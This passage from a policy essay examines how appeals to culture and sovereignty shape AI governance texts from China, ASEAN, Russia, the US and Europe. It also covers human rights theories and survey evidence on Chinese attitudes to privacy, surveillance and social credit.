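*Lost in Translation*, which appeared in August 2026, is one of the few studies to ask people who work on AI how they understand these values. The researchers identified 62 suitable experts, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Three of the 14 were in Bangladesh, two each in New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each in Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica. In Zoom interviews lasting 45 to 60 minutes, each expert defined bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context", then discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

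None of the interviewees rejected the values, but they often used the same words to mean something different from what the usual frameworks mean. They treated transparency as a way to earn trust, and thought that publishing technical details would not earn it. One described farmers who ask how an AI system predicts rain and become uneasy about sharing their data when no one can explain it. For many, fairness began with access, because a system that treats all its users alike is still unfair to people without electricity or a connection. Oguine and colleagues call these differences "translation gaps". They are the reverse of Bennoune's comparison between applying a right and translating, in which the words change but the substance stays the same.

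The researchers say that their findings do not generalize and that the interviewees do not represent their cultures. The study also has weaknesses that they do not mention. Asking people to define a value "based on your cultural context" encourages them to look for a cultural difference. The study had only one interviewee in France and one in the United States, so it cannot show that the answers are distinctively non-Western. Many people in Marseille or Detroit would also say that a service is unfair if they can't get it. People who work on AI ethics have often read the academic criticism of Western AI ethics and may repeat it.

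The paper's main quotation on privacy contrasts the West with "eastern and indigenous cultures" and describes how Māori people speak of "us" rather than "I". But the researchers interviewed nobody from East Asia, and they credit the quotation to a participant whom their list places in Bangladesh, although two other participants were in New Zealand. Either they mislabelled the speaker or an outsider was describing Māori culture, so readers cannot safely treat the quotation as Māori testimony. The study does show that informed people in several countries find individual consent too narrow, but it would take a survey to show how many of their compatriots agree.

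### Sharing rights without sharing a culture

Societies that understand the same values differently need some way to agree on rules. Taylor, Donnelly and the Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im have each proposed one that falls between relativism and the demand that every country do the same thing. A rule that officials may not pass data from a health app to the police shows how the three proposals differ.

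Taylor hoped for an "unforced consensus", in which people agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms are right. He quoted the French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who in 1949 was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, and equally certain that he could still agree in practice with people who justified them differently. A liberal could support the rule on health data because the records belong to the patient, and a Confucian could because officials who turn a health measure into a police tool have abandoned its public purpose. According to the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), Taylor's own example was the Buddhist reverence for life, which supports much the same norms as Western humanism from a very different starting point.

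People who agree on a rule for different reasons still disagree about what it requires when a case gets hard. Suppose a patient agrees to let the police see her records in exchange for a cheaper phone contract. If the rule protects the records because they are hers, she can waive the protection. But if it exists to keep a public system to its purpose, or to protect her family as well, her agreement doesn't settle the matter. Taylor expected that both the Western legal forms and the philosophy behind them would need modification, but he did not expect the work to be easy. At the Bangkok workshop where he presented the paper, Donald Emmerson raised the more practical problem that authoritarian states leave people little room to reach a consensus.

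Donnelly separates three levels of a right: a broad concept, such as a right to take part in government; the defensible conceptions of it; and the ways to implement each conception, such as different electoral systems. He expects wide agreement on concepts and welcomes variety in implementation. Under this scheme, every country would owe its people privacy in their health data, but one might enforce the rule through a regulator and another through the courts. Local activists in Asia, Africa, the Arab world and the United States seem to hold a similar view. The Carnegie Council's *Constructing Human Rights in the Age of Globalization* reports that their real disagreements are mostly about implementation and priorities, and much less about principles.

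Donnelly offers four criteria for judging when a country may depart from an international norm. First, the country may face different threats, though he thinks this argument seldom succeeds today, except possibly for indigenous peoples. Second, those who accept the rest of the system deserve a sympathetic hearing when they give serious reasons for a limited departure. Third, groups deserve the same hearing when a practice is deeply rooted or unusually important to them. Fourth, outsiders should tolerate less as the level of coercion rises.

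Donnelly's own example shows how much his scheme can permit. Under the Universal Declaration, freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, which most schools of Islamic law deny to Muslims. Donnelly thinks a ban on leaving Islam is "probably" compatible with the Declaration, as a different conception of the right, although executing someone for leaving is not. But the Declaration expressly includes this freedom, so the ban looks more like a refusal of part of the right. A government could similarly argue that its conception of privacy lets the police read health data. Donnelly's criterion of coercion would rule out the worst abuses, such as using the data to lock people up, but it might allow quiet monitoring.

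Goodhart (2008), in *Neither Relative nor Universal*, objects to the label "relative universality" because he thinks it conflates separate questions, such as how many states recognize a right and whether it has an objective foundation. In his view, human rights owe their legitimacy to their appeal, since anyone whom a husband, landlord, official or state might dominate has reason to want them. This answers the charge of parochialism better than a count of treaty ratifications does, because governments ratify treaties, whereas people who invoke a right against their government have chosen it for themselves.

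Baderin (2022) explains in *Engaging with Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights* that An-Na'im thinks human rights ought to be universal but will work only where they have cultural and religious legitimacy. In his view, people have to build that legitimacy through debate inside each tradition and dialogue between traditions, and must accept that the dialogue may change existing formulations of rights or even abolish them. Muslim reformers could defend the rule on health data by starting from the Quran's prohibition on spying, without first accepting a European theory of privacy.

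Baderin's students often ask whether this is cultural relativism under another name. An-Na'im prompts the question by saying that everyone is a cultural relativist, including liberals. He means that everyone sees rights from inside some culture, and that liberals mistake their view for a neutral one. He also holds that relativism has limits, so he is not claiming that a culture may opt out of rights.

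The most serious objection is that proposing reform can be dangerous. An-Na'im's teacher, Mahmud Mohamed Taha, proposed this kind of reform. Classical jurists held that some later verses of the Quran override earlier ones, and Taha wanted to reverse the order so that earlier verses on equality and freedom of belief would govern modern law. According to the chapter *Abdullahi An-Na'im* (2012), the Sudanese authorities publicly executed Taha as an apostate in Khartoum on 18 January 1985. In his case, the state decided which readings of the tradition were legitimate. Any debate about a tradition raises the question of who makes that decision, and the Carnegie Council's *Textual Interpretation* (1996) poses it directly.

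An-Na'im accepts that reformers need protection. In a passage that opens Baderin's earlier essay, *Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights*, he says that an Islamic debate cannot emerge or be effective without the security of a secular state. If so, some of the rights have to be in place before the debate that is supposed to justify them. The debate also might not lead to a secular state. Daniel Philpott, in The Immanent Frame's *Arguing with An-Na`im* (2008), agrees that compelled belief is incoherent, but points out that a state can leave belief free and still pass laws on religious grounds.

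Cultural claims deserve the most deference when the people affected can say for themselves what they value. When officials in China tried to extend the Health Code to other purposes, its users objected, and Wong took the backlash as evidence that they cared about privacy. A people that governs its own recordings can tell a company which uses of them it will accept. An academic reported that the farmers were uneasy about sharing their data, and the farmers themselves could confirm or correct that account.

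## How sovereignty and culture enter AI agreements, strategies and safeguards

Farmers and patients rarely speak for themselves in AI diplomacy. A foreign ministry drafts a sentence about respecting each country's culture or conditions, other ministries accept it, and most of the people it describes never hear of it. Such a sentence is often true and does no harm on its own, but it can be the first of four steps towards weaker protection:

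1. A text affirms sovereignty, "national conditions" or cultural difference.
2. The duty to protect rights drops out of the text, or remains with nobody to enforce it.
3. The rules that are left become voluntary.
4. Governments dismiss outside criticism of what they do as interference.

Diplomats may also take some of these steps for reasons unrelated to culture. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi opens with an Indian maxim about welfare and happiness for all (Free Press Journal, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* reported that 86 countries had signed it and that its initiatives were all voluntary. The maxim is an unlikely reason for that. The AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, contain no such maxim. Su (2022) notes in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights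 Law for AI Governance* that they promote AI that respects human rights and democratic values, yet they are not binding either.

Voluntary rules are normal in AI diplomacy, whoever writes them. In July 2026 China hosted a forum of APEC, a Pacific economic group that includes the United States. The forum's statement, published by APEC (2026), "encourages" members to share experience while bearing in mind their "diverse needs". The fact that a text is voluntary is therefore weak evidence that its appeal to culture is a pretext. Stronger evidence comes from checking whether a text that makes room for culture also keeps the duty to protect rights, and whether it leaves outsiders free to ask how a government is meeting that duty.

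### The wording of China's texts

In October 2023, China's president, Xi Jinping, announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a set of proposals for governing AI worldwide. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the word "rights" several times, but the holders are countries, humanity as a whole and "various groups". It says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and that developers should respect "the rights and interests of humanity". The phrase "human rights" does not appear. The Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, also uses *renlei quanyi*, "the rights and interests of humanity", rather than *renquan*, the ordinary term for human rights.

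As Charles Taylor explained, a right gives its holder a part in enforcing it. If a face recognition system mistakes a woman for a thief and the police detain her, she can complain that they violated her rights, but she cannot bring a case on behalf of humanity, whose interests a government may say it is already looking after.

The Initiative does call on governments to ensure personal privacy and avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender. It also calls for respect for relevant international law, which could include human rights treaties, but only those a state has joined. China signed the covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so this commitment does little for privacy or free expression there.

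The Initiative is more exact about sovereignty. It says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws, and the Chinese version adds that suppliers should accept its jurisdiction. A small country dealing with a large foreign technology company has good reason to want this rule, but the rule has no exception for laws that violate rights. A company that gives a dissident's chat records to the police because local law requires it may fall short of the UN Guiding Principles while complying with the Initiative.

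The Initiative opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The same sentence covers disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, which most governments oppose as well. But a foreign chatbot could also disturb a country's social order by accurately telling people how their leaders came to power. The sentence does not distinguish this from propaganda, so a government could call either one interference.

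The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), also from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has thirteen points and includes respect for national sovereignty among its guiding principles. Its best-known phrase comes in a point about power supplies, networks and data centres, which supports countries, especially in the Global South, in developing AI "in line with their national conditions". Read in context, the phrase means that a country with little electricity needs different technology from a country with plenty, though critics could easily read too much into it. Another point mentions "developmental differences", which are also economic, and the same sentence requires compliance with international law.

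The Action Plan never uses the phrase "human rights" either. It repeatedly mentions privacy and the "rights and interests" of women and children. It also promises to carry out the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024 and which commits them to human rights online. The omission therefore does not cancel any duty that states already have. It is likely to matter later, when officials use the plan as a model for a national strategy, because the plan includes sovereignty among its guiding principles but they would have to look in another document for human rights.

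Culture had become more prominent by July 2026, when the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), a yearly meeting in Shanghai, ended with a Chair's Statement. Its fifteenth point urges respect for "differences in histories, cultures, social systems and forms of civilization". The list recalls the Vienna Declaration of 1993, but that declaration goes on to oblige states to protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. The Chair's Statement instead includes social systems among the differences to be respected, and does not follow the list with a duty to protect human rights.

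Other Chinese documents from the same month have similar wording. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), a plan prepared under the guidance of China's industry ministry calls on countries to govern AI in ways suited to their national circumstances. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and that no country should "unilaterally impose rules on others". The ministry also wanted governments to lead and warned against letting companies govern in their place.

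These sentences are compatible with value pluralism, because a country can choose its own technology, and even its own regulator, without denying anyone's rights. The texts affirm difference and sovereignty at length but leave out the rule that limits both. None of them argues for cultural relativism, but a government that does can quote them and find nothing that contradicts its case.

### A text with both diversity and rights

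In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its list of values begins with human rights and human dignity. The list also includes diversity and inclusiveness, but respect for diversity must be consistent with international law, including human rights law. The Recommendation affirms national sovereignty over data on a similar condition.

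The Recommendation also states that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, and it calls on governments to assess the effects of AI on human rights. If a government quoted the passage on diversity to defend a system of mass surveillance, it would contradict the passage on mass surveillance.

China and Russia both adopted the agreement, so Chinese diplomats had accepted the phrase two years before the Initiative. China's later texts more likely omit it because drafters in Beijing were free to leave it out than because Chinese culture has no place for human rights. The drafters of an agreement among nearly all the world's governments had to include what other governments wanted.

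The Recommendation isn't binding, and no court can enforce it. Dignum, Carli and Tang (2025), researchers in Sweden and China, reviewed it with other international instruments for a meeting of Asian and European officials. Their paper, *Human Rights & Artificial Intelligence*, identified the lack of a universal, binding treaty on AI as a key gap. Like nearly all AI agreements, the Recommendation takes the third of the four steps. It doesn't take the second, because the text still contains the duty, and citizens and courts can use it.

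### China's case for equal participation

Much of the case China's leaders make for their AI proposals does not depend on claims about culture, and they do not present the proposals as a defence of surveillance or censorship. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening the Shanghai conference, Xi (2026) argued that AI draws on the collective wisdom of humanity and that its benefits should not go to only a few countries. He wanted to help developing countries build their own abilities and so avoid a "new historical injustice". He promised them 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

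A recent case helps explain the fear of dependence on foreign AI. On 12 June 2026, the US government moved to bar people outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, and the company suspended access everywhere. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported this, citing Reuters. A Nairobi hospital whose records system relied on one of those models would have lost access to it because of a decision in which no Kenyan took part. European lawmakers responded to the suspension by renewing their calls for digital independence from the United States.

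UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the argument about participation at the same conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer thought China's offer was more attractive than most of its earlier ones. She said developing countries cannot afford the best American models and are wary of following rules made in institutions they did not build.

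China has a strong case on participation and access. Governments that must live with AI rules have a claim to help write them, whether or not they are democratic. But Chinese diplomats sometimes take this claim too far. Equality among states concerns what one government may do to another. It does not determine what a government may do to its own citizens, who may have no say in AI rules at home or internationally.

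China's consistency is also open to question. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, proposed Taiwan as a test. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and the traditional characters that mainland China no longer uses. The project closely fits Xi's call to protect the uniqueness of cultures, but Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it. Beijing would reply that Taiwan is part of China and not a country. That argument is about sovereignty, and accepting it would let states decide which cultures AI must respect.

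### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has now built an institution around these ideas. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia signed too, so the membership is not limited to autocracies. Five more states, including Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University.

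In an article-by-article review of the agreement, Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, writes that WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks together. Its functions include matching members that need AI with members that supply it, and aligning members' strategies, rules and technical standards.

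Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership. It creates a Secretariat and a Council of member states, which makes the decisions. The Council can add subsidiary bodies, but the agreement establishes no court or committee to hear complaints, so a person harmed by a member state's use of AI cannot bring a case to WAICO. Many technical organizations offer no such recourse either, and the Universal Postal Union, whose scale of contributions WAICO has borrowed, is not expected to protect freedom of expression. WAICO's founders, however, want it to shape the rules for AI as a whole.

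The Council must seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With all 29 founders as members, a quorum would be 20, and if only those 20 attended and all of them voted, 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with very few members. Magliveras thinks it might eventually produce binding rules, which the UN would then find hard to ignore.

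The Chair's Statement from Shanghai lists WAICO's principles, which include the sovereignty of countries, "the diversity of civilizations" and the purposes of the UN Charter. One of the Charter's purposes is to promote respect for human rights. A member that wanted WAICO to consider rights could cite that purpose, although the statement does not spell it out as it does sovereignty and diversity.

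Human Rights in China, a campaign group based in New York, fears that WAICO will help spread a model of governance in which censorship counts as part of AI safety. Its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) bases this concern on China's domestic rules for generative AI, which treat some political content as a security risk. If WAICO's members aligned their safety standards with those rules, a model tested in Indonesia could fail for discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. WAICO has so far published no such standard, and Indonesia or Brazil could vote against one.

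WAICO is also in some tension with China's other commitments. The 2025 Action Plan calls the UN "the main channel" for AI governance, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Six days after the signing, China sent the UN a position paper that objects to "small-circle governance". China's answer is the fact that WAICO is open to all, but China devised the organisation and its headquarters are in Shanghai.

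### ASEAN's voluntary guide

Southeast Asia is a better example of weak safeguards because its governments chose a light approach together and the process is documented. In February 2024 the digital ministers of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, endorsed an entirely voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The guide sets out seven principles, including fairness, transparency, privacy and "human-centricity", and advises companies on assigning responsibility for AI, assessing risks and deciding how much human control to keep over decisions.

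Reuters saw an ASEAN draft in October 2023 and reported that the document asked companies to take cultural differences between countries into account and, unlike the European Union's AI Act, did not define any unacceptable uses. ASEAN had sent the draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. Technology executives told Reuters that they liked its business-friendly approach, which would limit the compliance burden in a region where local laws were already complicated. European officials had been touring Asia, trying to persuade governments to adopt binding rules like the EU's.

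In the draft, culture was something for companies to consider when designing and selling a product. A firm that followed this advice might stop its chatbot from recommending pork to Muslim users in Malaysia. This is sensible localization that takes nothing away from anyone. The draft made no appeal to cultural difference in the full sense, because it contained no claim that Southeast Asians have no interest in privacy.

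The guide is weak because it is voluntary. Suppose a bank in the region uses AI to score loan applications, and the system marks down everyone from one district. A rejected applicant can show that the bank ignored the principle of fairness, but the guide gives her no right to an explanation and no regulator to complain to. She has these only if her own country's law provides them. The executives' comments and ASEAN's practice of deciding by consensus, which allows the most reluctant member to set the limit, explain well enough why the guide is voluntary, and cultural difference adds little to that explanation.

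Later events support that reading. ASEAN issued another voluntary guide, on generative AI, in 2025, but some countries in the region have gone further on their own. Vietnam's parliament passed a binding AI law in December 2025. Shortly before that, Dignum and colleagues had contrasted the "soft law" of ASEAN and Singapore with binding frameworks in India, South Korea and Vietnam. South Korea's and Vietnam's binding rules would be hard to explain if Asian culture required light ones. But a binding law is not necessarily better for rights, since in a one-party state such as Vietnam it can strengthen officials as well as protect citizens from them.

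### Scarce capacity and economic choice

Instead of appealing to culture, governments with light AI rules can make the simpler argument that they cannot afford heavier ones. To supervise AI, a regulator needs engineers who could earn several times as much in industry, and it may need computing power to test models. Delegates at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 called for more investment in skills and institutions as well as hardware. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists both this and the protection of human rights among the recurring themes, which suggests that delegates saw no need to choose between them.

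The defence is often sound. Laos cannot inspect a frontier model as thoroughly as the European Union can, and a strict law that nobody enforces might protect people less than a modest, enforced one. A government may also openly decide to put investment ahead of tight control over companies. Voters can debate that choice using figures for jobs and growth, which is harder when a minister presents it as part of the national character.

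Limited capacity is a much better excuse for failing to supervise private companies than for failing to restrain the government itself, because supervision costs money and restraint usually costs very little. A ministry that cannot afford twenty AI auditors can still save money by not buying face recognition cameras. A government that pays for a national surveillance system contradicts itself when it says it is too poor to protect privacy.

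A government's conduct over time also helps show whether its incapacity is real. A government that lacks staff has reason to accept training and outside expertise, regulate the most dangerous uses first, and tighten its rules as it gains experience. One that wants to avoid constraints will refuse help with oversight even when someone else offers to pay. Neither pattern is conclusive, since governments turn down foreign advice for many reasons, but either is better evidence than the wording of a declaration.

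Light rules in one country can also weaken protection in others, because companies may move their work to wherever the law is most lenient, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Su argues that human rights law can help counter this by giving countries a common standard, and that it can hold companies to account in ways their own ethics codes cannot. Her expectations are modest, because human rights law is poorly enforced. She also warns that companies can reduce it to a set of indicators and meet those while avoiding the harder questions.

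### Russia and "traditional values"

Russia sponsored the UN resolutions on traditional values more than a decade before it joined WAICO. It joined together with five other former Soviet republics, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). A presidential decree of November 2022 officially defines Russia's traditional values, among them patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The list also includes human rights and freedoms. Russia's national AI strategy, as President Vladimir Putin first approved it in 2019, also includes the protection of human rights and freedoms among its principles.

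Russian officials cannot easily argue that human rights are foreign to their country's values, because their own president included them in a decree listing those values. But the list is long, and the values on it can conflict. If a user asks an AI system for criticism of the army, for example, freedom of expression supports providing it, while service to the fatherland supports refusing. A developer who had to respect every value on the list would need to know which takes priority, and in Russia the state decides that.

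Few people outside the state can review that ranking. In September 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and expulsion from the Council of Europe, Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so people in Russia can no longer take new complaints about their government to the court in Strasbourg. Russia has reached the second of the four steps because its documents still contain the duty to protect rights but it is no longer subject to that enforcement.

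### American and European exemptions

American officials use the language of cultural difference too. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China and the United States disagree on much of AI policy, but both tell the UN that outsiders must not impose rules on them.

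The American complaint is partly justified. The plan also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for face recognition and surveillance, and a government has good reason to resist that. But the appeal to American values has the same problem as the minister's appeal in the invented country with the cameras. Americans disagree about AI regulation. California's legislature, for example, passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models in 2025. Opposition to binding AI rules is one administration's policy, and many of the people it represents do not share it.

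Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, criticise the policy from the standpoint of American interests. They describe Washington as wary of multilateral forums and urge it not to reject every form of international involvement as a restriction on its sovereignty, because China will write the rules if the United States stays away. They also point out that China's approach to AI safety puts the security of the regime first. Both points may be right, but a government that objects when China exempts its politics from outside review is in a weak position to claim the same exemption.

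The American exemption extends to UNESCO's Recommendation. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the member states adopted the text in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again at the end of 2026, accusing the organization of advancing "divisive social and cultural causes". That accusation is close to the plainest form of an appeal to cultural difference. The withdrawal would take the United States out of the body responsible for the only global AI text that includes both diversity and human rights.

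Western governments also appeal to values when they decide whom to admit to their own groups. The Global Partnership on AI, which works through the OECD, wants to expand "on the basis of shared values", according to the summary of its February 2026 meeting (GPAI, 2026). In the same summary, it welcomes two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that has imprisoned people for their posts on social media. There may be good reasons to admit it, including its heavy investment in AI, but shared democratic values are not among them. WAICO is more candid on this point because it does not ask about its members' values.

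The nearest thing to a binding alternative is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and a human rights court. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and its preamble supports cooperation with other states that share the same values. Its body obliges states to protect human rights when they use AI, a duty that China's texts omit. But states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and they can choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or take other measures. The European Union's AI Act likewise excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. According to Magliveras, no state had ratified the convention by August 2026.

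A European interior minister who wants to use AI to search intercepted messages can therefore avoid both sets of rules by calling the purpose national security. The minister doesn't have to mention culture, but the effect on the people whose messages are searched may be the same as if he had. The convention still requires exempt activities to comply with human rights law and respect democratic institutions. In Europe, someone outside the government can enforce that requirement, because people who fail in the national courts can go to the European Court of Human Rights. People in China, Russia and the United States have no comparable court.

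## Surveillance defended as something the public accepts

Governments and companies can defend surveillance by saying that the people they watch do not mind, without citing a treaty or declaration. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, China's largest search company, did so at a forum in Beijing on 26 March 2018. According to Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People ‘Less Sensitive’ About Privacy?* (2018), he said that Chinese people were "more open and less sensitive about the privacy issue" and would often trade privacy for convenience, safety or efficiency.

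Many Chinese internet users were furious. Moore's *Permission denied?*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, quotes some asking "who told you we are willing to give up our data?" A comment by the newspaper Beijing News, published in China Daily's *Online trade of users' privacy for convenience too one-sided* (2018), pointed out that Baidu turns people's search histories into advertisements.

Others thought Li was stating a fact. A Beijing resident told Sixth Tone that users readily give Baidu Maps their location and hand over contact details for shopping coupons. But ABC News' *Why do the Chinese seem more willing to give up their privacy* quoted a Mr Liu in Shanghai, who said that people could not use the apps without giving up their privacy and that nobody offered them another option.

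Li also attached a condition that most of his critics ignored. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese internet users criticize Baidu CEO* reported him as saying that Baidu would use data if this benefited the user and the user agreed. Promising to ask for users' agreement makes little sense if they don't care about privacy. People who trade privacy for something else may also still value it highly. Only Li's claim that Chinese people are "less sensitive" describes a cultural difference, and he made it while running a company that makes money from their data.

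### China's privacy law

China's legislature has since passed a Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. It treats a person's face as sensitive information, which a company may normally process only for a specific purpose and with separate consent. The law allows cameras that identify people in public places only if they are needed for public security and marked with clear signs. Regulators can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its annual turnover for serious violations.

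Some Chinese citizens went to court before the law existed. In 2019 Guo Bing, who taught law in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that had started requiring season ticket holders to use face recognition. The courts ordered the park to delete his data and pay him about 1,000 yuan.

China's leaders had other reasons to pass the law, such as bringing technology companies under control. But the law, like China's AI rules, makes it hard for a Chinese company to call privacy a foreign idea.

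In China, state bodies may process personal information without consent when their legal duties require it, and they need not tell people if doing so would interfere with those duties. Laursen, in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, notes that even under newer rules on facial recognition, security forces do not need permission to identify people by their faces. Chinese officials can therefore say that their law ranks public security above privacy. This claim about conflicting values needs evidence about what the public thinks and what the police do.

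### What people tell pollsters

Much of the survey evidence concerns social credit, a loose group of schemes in which Chinese cities and companies rate how trustworthy people and businesses are. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, explains that most of the city schemes share records between offices and do not monitor anyone in real time. Cities put people on "redlists" for rewards and "blacklists" for penalties, which can include losing access to trains, loans or government jobs.

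Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65 in early 2018 and found that 80 per cent approved of social credit, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. She explains in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* that over 80 per cent used a commercial scheme, usually Sesame Credit, which offered benefits such as hiring things without a deposit. Of the respondents who lived in a place with a government pilot, only 11 per cent knew that they were part of it. Most people were therefore judging a commercial service they had joined rather than a government scheme.

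They had sensible reasons to approve. They had lived through food scandals and internet scams, and many households could not borrow because China lacked a well-developed credit rating system. They saw social credit as a way to make companies behave. Ess (2021), in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, describes a pluralist reading by Rockwell Clancy, who sees social credit as one way to make a very large society work, a problem that Western societies solved differently. Clancy's reading is a good argument for letting a country build its own institutions, although people anywhere might want such a scheme if their food was unsafe and their banks would not lend.

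Kostka also co-wrote the best international comparison, *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021). A Berlin survey firm questioned 6,633 people online in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in August and September 2019, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of facial recognition. The main question was "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" Later questions covered who should run it and what people thought of government surveillance.

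| Share who accept or support | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Its use by government | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Central government managing it | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Private companies managing it | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Government surveillance in general | 52% | 47% | 38% | 40% |

Chinese respondents were the most accepting on every question about the state, and 9 per cent of them opposed face recognition, compared with 31 per cent of Germans. A later paper, *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023), found a similar pattern across three technologies, with doubters making up no more than 10 per cent of people in China and about 30 per cent in Germany.

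But the size of the difference depends on the question. China leads Britain by 17 points on face recognition in general but by only 5 on government surveillance. Nearly half of the Chinese respondents did not say they supported government surveillance. Chinese respondents also trusted private companies with the technology about as little as Germans did, and much less than Americans did, which fits poorly with Robin Li's claim.

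Surveys by Chinese newspapers suggest the same distrust. In a Beijing News survey of 1,515 people, 87 per cent opposed face recognition in commercial areas, according to The Star's *Survey* (2021). In late 2019 a think tank linked to the *Southern Metropolis Daily* surveyed 6,152 people, and 80 per cent worried that poor security would leak their data, according to Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*. The think tank also found that about three-quarters of people wanted the option of older methods of identification, according to Kostka and colleagues.

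People are more accepting of government cameras. *Fear of nothing to hide?* combined a national survey with data on where the Chinese government had installed face recognition cameras, and found that the cameras did not make people more concerned about their information. In *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, Liu found that most urban adults favoured many parts of social credit, but that Communist Party members were slightly more opposed than other people to its harshest measures. He suggests that the Party may watch its own members more closely than it watches most citizens.

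Attitudes to privacy can also change within a generation, so a survey from 2018 or 2019 can't show that a culture's attitudes are permanent. Ess reports the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom's argument that Thai views of privacy are moving closer to Western ones, partly because young people want a less hierarchical society.

### Approval and fear

People may tell a pollster that they approve of surveillance because they are afraid to say anything else. Kostka and colleagues could not rule this out in China. Researchers try to measure such preference falsification with a list experiment, which lets people indicate an opinion without stating it directly.

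Suppose a polling firm directly asks people in the invented country whether they accept its police searching faces without a warrant, and 80 per cent say yes. The firm then randomly assigns 2,000 more people to two groups of 1,000. People in the control group see three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and report only how many they agree with, which averages 1.40. The treatment group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I accept police searches of faces without a warrant", and averages 1.95.

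Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.55 must come from the fourth statement, so about 55 per cent of people accept the searches. The 25-point gap between this and the 80 per cent is an estimate of preference falsification.

Someone who answers "two" does not reveal which two statements she agrees with. The protection fails if she agrees with none of the four, because "zero" reveals that she rejects the searches. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. The anonymity also makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 63 per cent, whereas a direct question to 1,000 people would be accurate to within about 2.5 points.

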